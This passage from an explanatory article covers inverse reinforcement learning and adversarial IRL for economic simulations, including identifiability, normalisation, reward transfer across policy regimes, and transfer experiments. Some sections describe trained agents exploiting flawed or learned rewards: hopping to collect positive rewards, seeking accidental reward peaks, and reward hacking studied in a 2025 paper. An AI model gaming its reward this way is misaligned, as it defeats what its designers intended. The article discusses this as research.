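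The estimate depends on how well the data cover each state. If only five buses reached month two with a worn engine, the 82 per cent would be little more than a guess, and the error would carry over to the weight. Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira reduced this problem by using the estimated weights to recalculate the choice probabilities and then estimating the weights again. More recent estimators use methods from reinforcement learning. Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt, for example, use a method related to Q-learning to calculate the future consequences directly from observed transitions, without a separate model of the dynamics.

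### Adversarial methods

Another approach trains two programs against each other. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, a classifier called the discriminator learns to distinguish the states and actions of real people from those of a simulated agent. The agent earns a higher reward the more its behaviour looks like that of the people. If $d(s,a)$ is the discounted frequency with which a state and action occur together, the best possible discriminator is

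$$D(s,a)=\frac{d_{\text{people}}(s,a)}{d_{\text{people}}(s,a)+d_{\text{agent}}(s,a)}$$

and the agent's reward is $\log D(s,a)$.

This signal trains the agent to imitate people, but it doesn't measure what they want, because the frequencies also depend on the dynamics. Danish drivers face a high tax on new cars, so they keep their old ones longer. A discriminator trained on their behaviour would therefore reward an agent for owning an old car, whether Danes like old cars or just can't afford new ones. If the government cut the tax, the same signal would still favour old cars. Once the agent imitates people perfectly, the discriminator outputs ½ for everything they do, so the signal no longer favours any of these actions over the others.

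Justin Fu and colleagues designed adversarial IRL (AIRL) in 2018 to extract a reward that would survive a change in dynamics. They gave the discriminator a particular structure:

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a|s)},\qquad f(s,a,s')=g(s,a)+\beta h(s')-h(s)$$

The term $g$ is the inferred reward. The other two terms have the form of potential shaping and are meant to absorb whatever reflects the future value of states.

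The earlier household, which could spend (10 now, then a state worth 40) or save (6 now, then a state worth 50), shows why the split is useful. Leaving randomness aside, a discriminator without the split would learn how much worse each action is than the best one, which is −5.5 for spending and 0 for saving. These numbers combine the household's tastes with the consequences of each action under the present rules. If $h$ equals the value of each state, 53.5 now and 40 or 50 next month, the reward for spending is

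$$g=-5.5-0.95\times40+53.5=10$$

and the same calculation for saving gives 6, so the split recovers the original reward. Fu and colleagues could prove that training finds the right $h$ only under restrictive conditions, including deterministic dynamics and a reward that does not depend on the action.

Details of the software can also produce good behaviour for the wrong reason. Gleave and Toyer warn that many programs implicitly give a reward of zero after an agent leaves the simulation. If the neural network can produce only positive rewards, the agent gains by staying in as long as possible, whatever else the reward contains. In a standard test with a hopping robot, a fixed positive reward at every step until the robot falls is enough to make it hop with apparent competence. A simulated firm might avoid bankruptcy for the same reason, even if the program had inferred nothing useful about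 its motives.

### Routes and serial fiction

Ziebart and colleagues first applied maximum entropy IRL to the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) extends the approach to the world's roads. Google's researchers used 110 million trips to infer a reward with 360 million parameters, in an environment with 200 million states, each a stretch of road. Rawat and Rust wrote in August 2026 that they knew of no larger published application.

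A single inferred reward covers every trip, whereas a decision rule copied from drivers needs separate instructions for each destination. Drivers going to different destinations make different turns at the same junction, but their dislike of unpaved roads is the same wherever they are going.

The existing system in this study used a hand-designed reward, which makes the comparison unusually relevant to simulations. That reward was the predicted travel time plus penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The table gives the share of car trips in nine test cities for which the recommended route exactly matched the driver's.

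| Reward | Parameters worldwide | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| **Travel time only** | – | 40.3% |
| **Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties** | – | 42.7% |
| **Inferred, weighted sum of features** | 3,900 | 45.5% |
| **Inferred, neural network** | 144,000 | 46.3% |
| **Inferred, neural network plus a term for each road link** | 360 million | 50.3% |

For cars worldwide, the largest model raised exact matches between recommended and actual routes from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent, a relative gain of about 16 per cent. The relative gain for mopeds and scooters in the test cities was about 24 per cent. The average overlap between recommended and actual routes improved less, from 69 to 72 per cent for cars worldwide.

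More than half of the gain in the test cities came from the terms for individual road links. These terms improve recommendations on existing roads, but a planner could not use them to predict traffic on a road that hasn't been built. Some of them correct map errors rather than reflect drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model assigned the gated stretch a large positive reward. Rewards inferred in one region also predicted routes less well in others.

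The trips came from people using the app's navigation, so some drivers were probably following its suggestions rather than their own preferences. Each inference also started from the hand-designed reward and adjusted it. The study is therefore strong evidence that data can improve a hand-designed reward within one regime, but it doesn't test whether the inferred reward would hold under a new regime, such as one with a road toll.

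Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), in *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, used AIRL to study how a publisher of serial fiction should price its episodes, a question closer to economic policy. After each episode, readers can pay for the next one, wait until it becomes free, or stop reading the story. The data cover 15 months of reading and payments. The state includes the text of the episodes, so the inferred reward can depend on what happens in the story.

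The original AIRL cannot reliably separate $g$ from $h$ when the reward depends on the action, as it does when readers pay. Lee and colleagues therefore fix two numbers in advance. According to the documentation of *AIRL-Het*, econirl's software version of their method, the reward for giving up a story is set to zero, and so is $h$ once the reader has left. All other rewards are relative to giving up, which is convenient but also a substantive assumption. If some readers leave because they have found a better book, the attraction of that book will appear in the inferred rewards as a dislike of the story they left.

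The method can also infer different rewards for different groups of readers. It repeatedly assigns each reader to the group whose decision rule best explains their choices, then infers each group's reward again. Two groups, one that mostly pays and one that mostly waits, accounted for most of the reading and nearly all purchases. Lee and colleagues then simulated other pricing schemes and predicted that free episodes can increase a reader's later purchases. According to Rawat and Rust, Lee and colleagues also found that the publisher would earn more by charging for the most gripping episodes and leaving weaker ones free, so that readers don't stop at them.

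### What the methods assume

All these methods infer what people want by assuming a theory of how people choose. The usual theory is that people choose the best action apart from random variation of a known kind, have correct beliefs about the dynamics, discount the future at a rate the analyst knows, and care only about the features in the model. If one of these assumptions is false, it causes errors in the inferred reward.

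The bus example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the true cost of running a worn engine for a month is 1, and the analyst infers this cost from the average number of months with worn engines, under the usual assumptions.

| How the manager actually decides | Average months with a worn engine | Inferred monthly cost (true cost: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **As the analyst assumes** | 1.00 | 1.00 |
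| **Ignores the following month** | 1.27 | 0.68 |
| **Wrongly believes that a new engine wears out in a month** | 1.27 | 0.68 |
| **Thinks about replacement only half the time** | 1.47 | 0.39 |
| **Also dislikes the disruption of a replacement, at a cost of 0.5** | 1.22 | 0.74 |

All five managers dislike worn engines equally, but the analyst concludes that four of them dislike worn engines less than they actually do. Month-by-month data would reveal some of these errors, because the model would fit one month better than the other. However, the short-sighted manager and the misinformed one make the same choices every month, so no amount of data from this regime could distinguish them, even though they would react differently to a leaflet about how long new engines last.

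Most methods assume that the discount factor is the same for every month of delay. Skalse and Abate cite extensive evidence that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Someone with such preferences may sincerely plan to save next month but spend the money when that month comes. Standard methods would have to attribute this to a taste for spending. Owain Evans and colleagues have adapted IRL to an approximation of hyperbolic discounting, and Sumeet Singh and colleagues to risk-averse people.

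Economists call the assumption of correct beliefs rational expectations. Rawat and Rust point out that methods that learn directly from observed transitions also rely on it, because they substitute what actually happened for what people expected. Tennis provides a rare test of the assumption, since a professional server's reward is almost certainly to win. Axel Anderson and colleagues could take that reward as known and infer the players' beliefs. They attribute the players' imperfect choices of where to serve to mistaken beliefs about their chances. If they had assumed correct beliefs, they would have had to conclude that the players liked certain serves. Households' beliefs about inflation or their chances of losing a job are probably no more accurate, and their rewards are much less obvious than those of tennis players.

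An analyst can also be wrong about which options people have. Rachel Freedman and colleagues found, in Skalse and Abate's summary, that this error can be catastrophic. For example, a household that pays high interest on a credit card may have no access to a cheaper loan. If the analyst assumes that it could get one, the inferred reward will include a preference for expensive debt.

The methods also need data that follow the same people through a sequence of choices. If each household is interviewed only once, a survey shows who is in debt, but not what led to the debt or what the household did next. Lasting differences between households are also hard to distinguish from temporary circumstances. The documentation for the econirl software advises against inferring separate rewards for groups if each person appears only once or briefly. Lickel's proposal to infer household rewards from surveys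 would therefore be hard to carry out unless the same households were interviewed repeatedly.

As with hand-designed rewards, a good fit under the conditions observed is weak evidence that the model's assumptions are true. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, three theories of how drivers plan, each combined with the largest reward model, matched between 49.9 and 50.3 per cent of car trips. The best of them assumed that drivers weigh up many possible routes for the next ten steps and then follow the single best route. A reward with so many parameters can probably compensate for much of the error in a theory of planning, at least on roads and trips like those in the data.

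Skalse and Abate report that Alex Chan and colleagues tested IRL with several models from behavioural psychology and found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that preferring the simplest overall explanation is not enough to learn people's biases from the same data as their reward. A manager who always picks the best action for a goal behaves exactly like one who has the opposite goal and always picks the worst action for it, and the second explanation is hardly more complicated than the first. To rule it out, the analyst needs information from outside the choices, such as what the manager says about engines or a reasonable assumption that people don't systematically defeat their own aims.

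## What behaviour in one regime reveals about behaviour in another

Even with unlimited data and correct assumptions about how people choose, an analyst can infer the wrong reward. The error may not affect predictions for the existing regime but may greatly affect predictions for a new one.

### Two rewards behind the same choices

A household either spends some money or saves it. Under what we can call the nest-egg reward, spending pays 1 now, while saving pays nothing now but leads to a state worth 2 next period. With a discount factor of 0.9, saving is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The softmax formula then gives the chance that the household saves:

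$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1.8-1)}}=69.0\%$$

A different reward, the thrift reward, gives the household 0.8 for the act of saving, nothing for spending and nothing later. Saving is again better by 0.8, so the household again saves 69.0 per cent of the time.

Suppose the government withdraws deposit insurance, and savings survive only half the time. Under the nest-egg reward, saving is now worth 0.9 × ½ × 2 = 0.9, slightly less than spending. The thrift reward doesn't depend on what happens to the money.

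| | Spending now | Saving now | Having savings later | Saves when savings are safe | Saves when half are lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nest-egg reward** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 69.0% | 47.5% |
| **Thrift reward** | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 69.0% | 69.0% |

An analyst who settled on the thrift reward would therefore advise the government that deposit insurance has no effect on saving.

The two rewards differ only by potential shaping, which subtracts the potential of the present state and adds the discounted potential of the next one. Shaping turns the nest-egg reward into the thrift reward if the potential is 1 for the present state, 2 for having savings and 0 for having none. The reward for spending becomes 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, the reward for saving becomes 0 − 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8, and the reward for having savings becomes 2 − 2 = 0.

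The equivalence holds only while saving always succeeds. If it succeeds half the time, the same potentials turn the reward for saving into −1 + 0.9 = −0.1 instead of 0.8.

### What choices leave open

Choice frequencies reveal only how much better one action is than another:

$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{save})}{\pi(\text{spend})}=Q(\text{save})-Q(\text{spend})$$

The household's 69.0 per cent corresponds to a difference of 0.8, which many combinations of present reward and future value can produce. In a model with ten states and three actions, the reward consists of 30 numbers. The choice probabilities in each state sum to one, so the data contain only 20 independent numbers. The ten missing numbers, one per state, correspond to the ten values of the potential.

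Economists call a quantity identified if unlimited data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. The reward is not identified without further assumptions, so the analyst has to add some, usually a normalisation that fixes the reward for one action in every state, often at zero. An analyst who set the reward for spending and the rewards in both later states to zero would infer the thrift reward.

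Rawat and Rust call this kind of assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong one can fit the observed choices perfectly and still mispredict. Choosing a reward formula with only a few weights avoids an explicit normalisation, but the formula can contain the same assumption in a less visible form. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, show that any restrictions just sufficient to determine the reward are equivalent to fixing the rewards for one action. If the formula is more restrictive than that, the data can at least contradict it.

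The extreme case is an estimator that needs no economics at all:

$$\hat r(s,a)=\log\pi(a|s)$$

If the reward is the log of each choice's observed probability, the household gets −0.37 for saving and −1.17 for spending. The value of the present state is then log(0.69 + 0.31) = 0, and the same holds for every state in any model, because probabilities sum to one. An agent with this reward never has a reason to plan ahead. It imitates the observed choices exactly and keeps making the same choices in each state after any reform. Skalse and Abate note that inferring the correct preferences is not fundamentally important if the aim is only to copy behaviour, but is crucial if the aim is to understand someone's motives.

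### Predictions that survive a wrong normalisation

Some predictions are the same under every reward that fits the data, so the analyst can make them without knowing which reward is right. Kalouptsidi and colleagues worked out which predictions these are and gave the example of a firm that decides each period whether to operate in a market. The firm pays 9 to enter and a fixed 5.5 per period to operate, and receives 10 for its equipment (the scrap value) when it leaves. It also earns a variable profit that depends on demand.

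Researchers can often calculate variable profits from prices and quantities, but they very rarely have data on entry costs and scrap values. They typically set either the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero and infer the rest.

| | Truth | Inferred with scrap value set to 0 | Inferred with fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scrap value** | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| **Cost of entry** | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
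| **Fixed cost per period** | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |

All three columns imply identical behaviour because they are again shaped versions of one another. With the model's discount factor of 0.95, a potential of 10 for being in the market changes the scrap value to 10 − 10 = 0, the reward for entering to −9 + 9.5 = 0.5, and the fixed cost to 5.5 + 10 − 9.5 = 6. A potential of −110 produces the last column.

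Suppose the government wants to encourage entry. It can pay firms a grant of 0.9 or cover 10 per cent of their entry costs. Since the true cost is 9, the two subsidies are worth the same. The table shows the chance that a firm enters when demand is low.

| | Truth | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No subsidy** | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| **Grant of 0.9** | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
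| **10 per cent of entry costs** | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

Under either normalisation, the prediction is correct for the grant but wrong for the percentage subsidy, and one of the subsidy predictions has the wrong sign. With the scrap value set to zero, the firm appears to receive 0.5 for entering, so a 10 per cent cut takes away 0.05 and acts as a small tax. With the fixed cost set to zero, the subsidy is worth 11.35, and the firm leaves and re-enters repeatedly to collect it.

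The grant is easier to analyse because choices reveal the difference in discounted reward between always operating and always staying out, and a grant changes this difference by a known amount. A percentage subsidy changes it by an amount that depends on the entry cost, which choices don't reveal. Similarly, in the saving example, a bonus of 0.3 for saving raises the saving rate to 75.0 per cent under both the nest-egg and the thrift reward.

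When a policy pays people money, the analyst can treat a grant in euros as a known addition to the reward only if they know how much reward a euro is worth. Data from one regime can reveal this if prices or returns vary enough. Estimating it is harder with the curved household rewards common in simulations, because the same grant is worth more to a household that consumes little.

| Change | Example | Do choices under the old regime determine behaviour under the new one? |
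|---|---|---|
| **A known amount added to a reward** | A fixed grant for entering a market | Yes |
| **An option removed** | Abolition of a welfare programme | Yes, if the other options lead to the same results as before |
| **Different fluctuations in outside conditions** | More volatile demand | Yes, if the analyst knows how these conditions enter the reward |
| **A percentage change in one cost** | A subsidy of 10 per cent of entry costs | Only in special cases |
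| **Different consequences of an action** | Riskier saving | Only in special cases |
| **One group's costs given to another** | Entry costs in one town lowered to those in another | Only in special cases |
| **A new option** | A new type of loan | Only if its reward and consequences are mixtures of those of existing options |

An analyst can predict the effect of more volatile demand, even though it changes the dynamics, because a single firm cannot influence demand and data on prices and quantities show how much profit each level of demand brings. When Kalouptsidi and colleagues made all levels of demand equally likely in each period, the true model and both normalised ones predicted the same behaviour. By the same logic, data on households might support a prediction about more volatile wages, but would not support one about the length of credit records, because a household's own default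 creates the record.

The normalisation also matters in real data. Kalouptsidi and colleagues studied farmers in several hundred US counties who decide each year whether to plant crops. An earlier model by Paul Scott set the fixed reward for leaving a field out of crops to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues replaced this assumption with land sale data. If the price of a field equals its value to the owner, the analyst can observe the value of a state directly and calculate the rewards from it.

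The estimate based on land prices put the cost of taking a field out of crops, when it had just grown them, at about $2,380 an acre, rather than the zero assumed in the other version of the model. Both versions nevertheless predicted the same long-run response of land use to a lasting change in the returns from crops. They predicted different responses, some in opposite directions, to a rise in the cost of replanting, such as a fertiliser tax would cause. Land prices are a better basis for the reward than a zero chosen for convenience, but using them this way relies on a simple theory of the land market.

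Predicting behaviour correctly is not enough to predict welfare. Suppose a policy doubled every reward in the saving example. The household would save 83.2 per cent of the time under both rewards, but its expected total reward would rise by 1.6 under the nest-egg reward and by 0.6 under the thrift reward. A simulated government that adds up households' rewards could therefore misjudge a policy even if it predicted everyone's behaviour correctly. Fixed grants avoid this problem too, since the bonus of 0.3 for saving is worth 0.22 to the household under either reward.

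When the data don't determine a prediction, an analyst can report a range. If having savings is worth between 0 and 2, the saving rate after the loss of deposit insurance lies between 47.5 and 69.0 per cent. If the analyst can justify a minimum value of 1, the upper limit falls to 58.7 per cent. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues develop methods for calculating such ranges in realistic models, where adding mild assumptions can gradually narrow the range.

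### What a second regime adds

Suppose the analyst also observes the household after savings have become risky and finds that it saves 47.5 per cent of the time. The advantage of saving over spending has fallen from 0.8 to −0.1. The only thing that changed is that the chance of keeping the savings halved, so the fall of 0.9 must equal half the discounted value $w$ of having them:

$$0.9=\tfrac12\times0.9\times w,\quad\text{so}\quad w=2$$

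Before the reform, the consequences of saving therefore added 1.8 to its value. Its total advantage over spending was only 0.8, so the act of saving itself must give 1 less reward than spending. These are the numbers in the nest-egg reward. The thrift reward is ruled out because it implies that the reform would not have changed the saving rate.

The same method works in larger models. In regime $i$, the soft Bellman equation implies that

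$$r(s,a)=\log\pi_i(a|s)+V_i(s)-\beta\sum_{s'}p_i(s'|s,a)\,V_i(s')$$

The analyst can observe everything on the right-hand side except the values $V_i$. If the reward is the same in both regimes, the right-hand sides for the two regimes must be equal for every state and action. With ten states and three actions, this gives 30 equations for 20 unknown values. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that these equations determine the reward up to a constant if the regimes differ in the right way, and that two regimes are typically enough.

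A difference in patience can help identify the reward, as a difference in dynamics can. If one group of households had a discount factor of 0.9 and another 0.5, the gap between their saving rates would reveal the value of savings, but the analyst would need to know both discount factors. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse combinations of two or three regimes that differ in dynamics, discount factors or both. According to Rawat and Rust, the paper also proves that an inferred reward can give correct predictions for a new regime even if the observed regimes don't fully identify the reward.

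These theorems assume unlimited data. With a limited sample, the precision of the estimate depends heavily on how much the regimes differ. Suppose the analyst observes 1,000 households in each regime. If the chance of keeping savings falls from 100 to 50 per cent, the estimate of the value of savings has a standard error of about 0.2, small compared with the true value of 2. If the chance falls only to 95 per cent, the standard error is about 2.1, and the estimate is nearly useless.

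This is because the errors the analyst can't detect are now almost the same in both regimes. When savings are safe, the analyst can't detect an error that raises the value of having savings by 1 and lowers the reward for saving by 0.9. The 0.9 becomes 0.855 when 95 per cent survive, and 0.45 when half survive.

In 2024, Andreas Schlaginhaufen and Maryam Kamgarpour used the angles between such sets of undetectable errors to study when a reward transfers. In the saving example, the angle between the safe regime and the one with 50 per cent survival is about 18 degrees, compared with 1.5 degrees for 95 per cent survival. A small angle means that a reward inferred in one regime will work well in the other, but also that observing the second regime adds little information about the reward. The effects of small policy changes are therefore easy to predict, but observing them does little to help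 the analyst predict the effects of large ones.

All of these results require the reward to be the same in both regimes. Suppose a public campaign for thrift accompanied the loss of deposit insurance, and the saving rate fell only to 55 per cent. The analyst would then attribute the whole change in behaviour to the change in risk and calculate the value of having savings as 1.3 instead of 2. Comparisons between countries have the same weakness if their residents want different things.

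### Error that more data cannot remove

Analysts usually have data from a few regimes and want predictions for another. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the error in such predictions can be divided into two parts. The reward in their setting is a weighted sum of known features. A researcher first observes an expert under each of several available regimes, then repeatedly chooses the regime expected to give the most information about the weights that are still uncertain.

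For each regime, they calculate how sensitive the best behaviour is to every possible change in the weights. If behaviour doesn't respond at all to some change, no amount of data from that regime can detect it. The changes that the observed regimes can detect between them form the identifiable subspace, which has $d_U$ dimensions. After $n$ rounds with $m$ observed sequences of choices in each, the loss from using the inferred reward in any regime $P$ is

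$$\text{loss}(P)=\tilde{O}\left(\frac{d_\star\,d_U}{nm}\right)+O\left(g_\perp(P)\,B^2\right)$$

The loss is how much worse an agent does on the true reward plus the bonus for randomness when it follows the best decision rule for the inferred reward. The symbol $O$ denotes an upper bound up to constant factors, and $\tilde O$ denotes one up to constant and logarithmic factors.

The first term falls towards zero as the total number of observed sequences, $nm$, grows. Here $d_\star$ is a version of $d_U$ that accounts for noise in the data. The second term doesn't contain $nm$, so more data from the same regimes won't reduce it. $B$ is a limit on the size of the weights. The important quantity is $g_\perp(P)$, which measures how strongly behaviour in regime $P$ depends on changes in the weights that don't affect behaviour in any observed regime.

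An analyst who has seen the household only with safe savings can reduce the first term by using a larger sample to measure the 69.0 per cent more precisely. But if the analyst has settled on the thrift reward and savings then become risky, a loss of 0.094 remains however large the sample is. This loss is less than a tenth of the reward for spending, because the household is nearly indifferent between spending and saving after the reform, yet the predicted saving rate is wrong by 21.5 percentage points. A small loss may be acceptable when the aim is to control a robot, but a simulation has to predict how many people save.

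The second term is zero if every change in the weights that would affect behaviour in the new regime would also affect it in at least one observed regime. Analysts can check this before inferring the weights, because the identifiable subspace depends on the features and the dynamics but not on the true weights. If the check fails, a small pilot scheme could help more than a larger sample. For the household, a pilot that made savings less safe would provide information about the weights that decades of further data on safe savings could not.

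The theorem covers models with a limited number of states and an expert whose choices follow the softmax formula with a known degree of randomness. Villin and colleagues also allow for experts who don't choose this way, but this adds an error proportional to how far those experts fall short of the best behaviour. The added error would probably be large for real households.

How the analyst combines inference and simulation also matters. The obvious procedure is to infer a reward from the old regime and then train agents on it in the new one, as Lickel proposes for macroeconomic simulations. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that errors from the first stage pass directly into the second. They propose solving the equations for both regimes together, in a way that cancels most of the effect of small first-stage errors.

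However, Hao and colleagues define the transferred reward only after choosing a normalisation, and their guarantees concern how accurately an analyst can estimate that reward. If the analyst set the reward for spending and the rewards in later states to zero, the method would converge on a saving rate of 69.0 per cent after the loss of deposit insurance, which is wrong however precisely it is estimated.

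### Why AIRL's guarantee rarely covers economic rewards

Adversarial IRL (AIRL) appears to avoid this problem because its discriminator has separate terms for the reward ($g$) and the potential ($h$). Rawat and Rust explain that Fu and colleagues proved that $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant if the dynamics are deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the analyst restricts $g$ to depend only on the state.

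These conditions help because they make shaping detectable. Suppose two actions in the same state lead to different next states. If $h$ were wrong by different amounts in those next states, $g$ would need a different value for each action to compensate. But $g$ cannot depend on the action, so $h$ must be wrong by the same amount in both. If enough such pairs link all the states, $h$ is wrong by the same constant everywhere, and $g$ is correct up to a constant.

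Once $g$ can depend on the action, it can compensate for any error in $h$. In the saving example, the nest-egg and thrift rewards give exactly the same discriminator when each is combined with its own state values as $h$, so training cannot favour one over the other.

Economic rewards usually depend on actions, since people enjoy what they buy and dislike the hours they work. The dynamics are rarely deterministic either, because people lose jobs, fall ill and face changing prices. An analyst could try to make the reward depend only on the state by recording last month's spending in this month's state. But if the state also records the circumstances of that spending, two states with different histories never follow from the same earlier state, so the links required for the proof are missing.

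Forcing $g$ to depend only on the state doesn't help if the true reward depends on the action. In the saving example, the analyst would have to attribute the whole advantage of 0.8 to the value of having savings, which would be 0.8/0.9 = 0.89. This reward also fits the 69.0 per cent saving rate perfectly. After the loss of deposit insurance, it predicts a saving rate of 59.9 per cent, but the nest-egg household saves 47.5 per cent of the time.

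Lee and colleagues assigned zeros to readers who give up a story, a normalisation that carries the same risk as setting a firm's scrap value to zero. Their predictions about a higher or lower price per episode could still hold if zero is the wrong value, provided the data show how much readers dislike paying. Predictions about a longer or shorter wait for free episodes are less secure, because the waiting time is part of the dynamics.

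## Transfer experiments with artificial agents

Researchers can check a reward inferred from an artificial agent's behaviour because they know the agent's true reward, whereas nobody knows the true reward of real households. They write a reward, train an agent on it (the "expert") and record its behaviour. They then give the inference method the recordings but not the reward. Finally, they change the dynamics, train a new agent on the inferred reward, and use the true reward to score its behaviour.

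The researchers give the expert a single reward and hold it fixed when the dynamics change, but it is uncertain whether people have such a reward. In the newest experiments, the expert's choices also follow the softmax formula that the methods assume. A method that fails under these conditions will probably fail with real data too. Success would show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not whether households have a stable reward to infer.

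### A moved wall and a disabled ant

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced AIRL and two transfer tests that later researchers have often repeated. In the maze test, a moving point has to reach a goal. A wall forces the expert to go around on the left, and the researchers then move the wall so that the new agent has to go around on the right. In the ant test, a simulated four-legged robot learns to run, and the researchers then shrink and disable its two front legs.

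Copying the expert's decision rule failed in both tests. On the intact ant, the imitation method GAIL had learned to run nearly as well as possible. On the disabled ant, the same decision rule produced no forward movement and scored an average of −58.8 over five runs. A new agent trained on the reward that AIRL had inferred scored 130.3. It learned to turn its body to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, which the expert had never done. The inferred reward therefore captured enough of the goal to produce a new way of moving, but the agent scored only about 41 per cent as much as one trained on the true reward, which scored 315.5.

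Inferring a reward brought no clear advantage when the environment stayed the same. Fu and colleagues also compared AIRL with GAIL on four standard tasks without transfer, and each method scored higher on two.

AIRL succeeded in the transfer tests only when the inferred reward was restricted to depend on the state alone. In a small random model with 16 states and 4 actions, this version recovered the true reward and produced the best possible behaviour under new dynamics. When the inferred reward could also depend on the action, the new agent did only slightly better than one acting at random. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) repeated the maze and ant tests and found the same pattern.

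| AIRL's inferred reward depends on | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| **State only** | −8.1 | 175.5 |
| **State and action** | −19.3 | 46.1 |

Higher scores are better in both tests. The theory in the previous section predicts this result. Unfortunately, economists usually need the weaker version.

The restriction can also lower performance. One of the four standard tasks uses the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward includes a penalty for the effort of each action. AIRL scored 1,840 on this task when its reward could depend on the action, but only 892 when it could not. A reward that ignores actions cannot include this penalty, which probably explains at least part of the difference.

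Later researchers had trouble reproducing AIRL's transfer results. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that the reward inferred by a faster variant could not be used to retrain the altered ant. It suggests that the way Fu and colleagues changed the legs may have made their test easier. In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) found that AIRL performed poorly even at plain imitation, despite extensive tuning.

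Both teams had combined AIRL with an off-policy learning algorithm, which reuses experience gathered under the agent's earlier decision rules. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this choice caused the trouble because off-policy learning makes inferring the reward unstable. Once the reward is finished, however, off-policy learning is in their view the more efficient way to train a new agent. They therefore use an on-policy algorithm to infer the reward and an off-policy one in the new environment, and report much better transfer. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests the same combination on a maze and an ant, and finds that performance suffers if either stage uses the other type of algorithm.

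Zhang and colleagues also give a condition under which a state-only reward should transfer to any dynamics, and show that large random environments nearly always meet it. If $P$ is the matrix of probabilities of moving between states when the expert acts, and $I$ is the identity matrix, the condition is that the rank of $P-I$ is one less than the number of states. But this can't be sufficient. Suppose an environment has three states that follow one another in a fixed cycle, whatever the agent does. The rank of $P-I$ is then 2, as required, but nothing about the expert's reward can be inferred from its behaviour, because its actions have no effect. Their experiments support their proposal better than this theorem does.

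### Training a new agent on a finished reward

A modeller who wants to use an inferred reward in a simulation has to freeze it and train new agents on it. This can fail even if the dynamics stay the same. In adversarial methods, the reward and an agent develop together, and at each stage the reward only has to correct that agent's current mistakes. Ni and colleagues argue that such a reward cannot train another agent from scratch. Fu and colleagues' ant is a counterexample, but other rewards may still fail, and a modeller who looks only at the original agent will not notice.

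*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) studied these failures with rewards learned from comparisons instead of demonstrations. A program compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and tended to pick the clip with the higher true reward. A neural network learned a reward that fitted these choices, while the agent trained on that reward and supplied new clips. McKinney and colleagues then froze the reward and trained new agents on it.

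In tests with the half-cheetah, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original agent trained between comparisons. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each. The longer the original agent trained, the better it ran, but the worse the new agents did. When it trained for 8 million steps in total, most of the clips compared showed good running, whereas with 1 million they covered a much wider range of behaviour. The researchers suggest that the rewards from longer training gave poor guidance to agents that still moved clumsily, as every new agent does at first.

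The cause was clearer in a grid of 400 cells, divided into two rooms with a narrow opening between them. The true reward favoured staying in the inner room. The original agents seldom left it, so the data barely constrained the learned reward for the outer room, and the network sometimes assigned places there a higher reward than anywhere in the inner room. Some new agents did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse and received almost no reward.

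Averaging the rewards of five networks eliminated these failures, because the average had fewer accidental peaks. The original agents performed about equally well with one network or five, so their performance did not reveal the problem. In a simpler grid, the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards grew as training continued, but new agents still did well. Measuring the distance between rewards therefore cannot replace training new agents.

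The same problem could easily arise with households. If few of the observed households went bankrupt, the data would hardly constrain the reward a neural network assigns to bankruptcy. Simulated households that begin by acting at random would go bankrupt often, and if the network happened to assign bankruptcy a high reward, they would learn to seek it. A formula with a few weights is less prone to this because each weight applies in every state, although the formula may still be wrong for bankrupt households.

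*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct flawed rewards in simulators of traffic control, blood glucose monitoring and a pandemic. New agents trained on the corrected rewards behaved almost optimally in all three. In the glucose simulator, however, their behaviour deteriorated if they trained for much longer than the agents used during the correction. The paper recommends training new agents for the same length of time. This is awkward for modellers, who normally train agents for longer to make sure they have finished learning.

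### Observing one regime or several

Villin and colleagues, whose theorem separates the transfer error that more data can remove from the rest, also compared IRL with imitation in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. For each of 20 random seeds, they drew a reward and built ten training regimes with different dynamics. They gave each method 100 demonstrations of 100 steps each, then tested it in 1,000 new regimes. Actions had deterministic results in the training regimes but random ones in the new regimes, so no test regime repeated a training regime.

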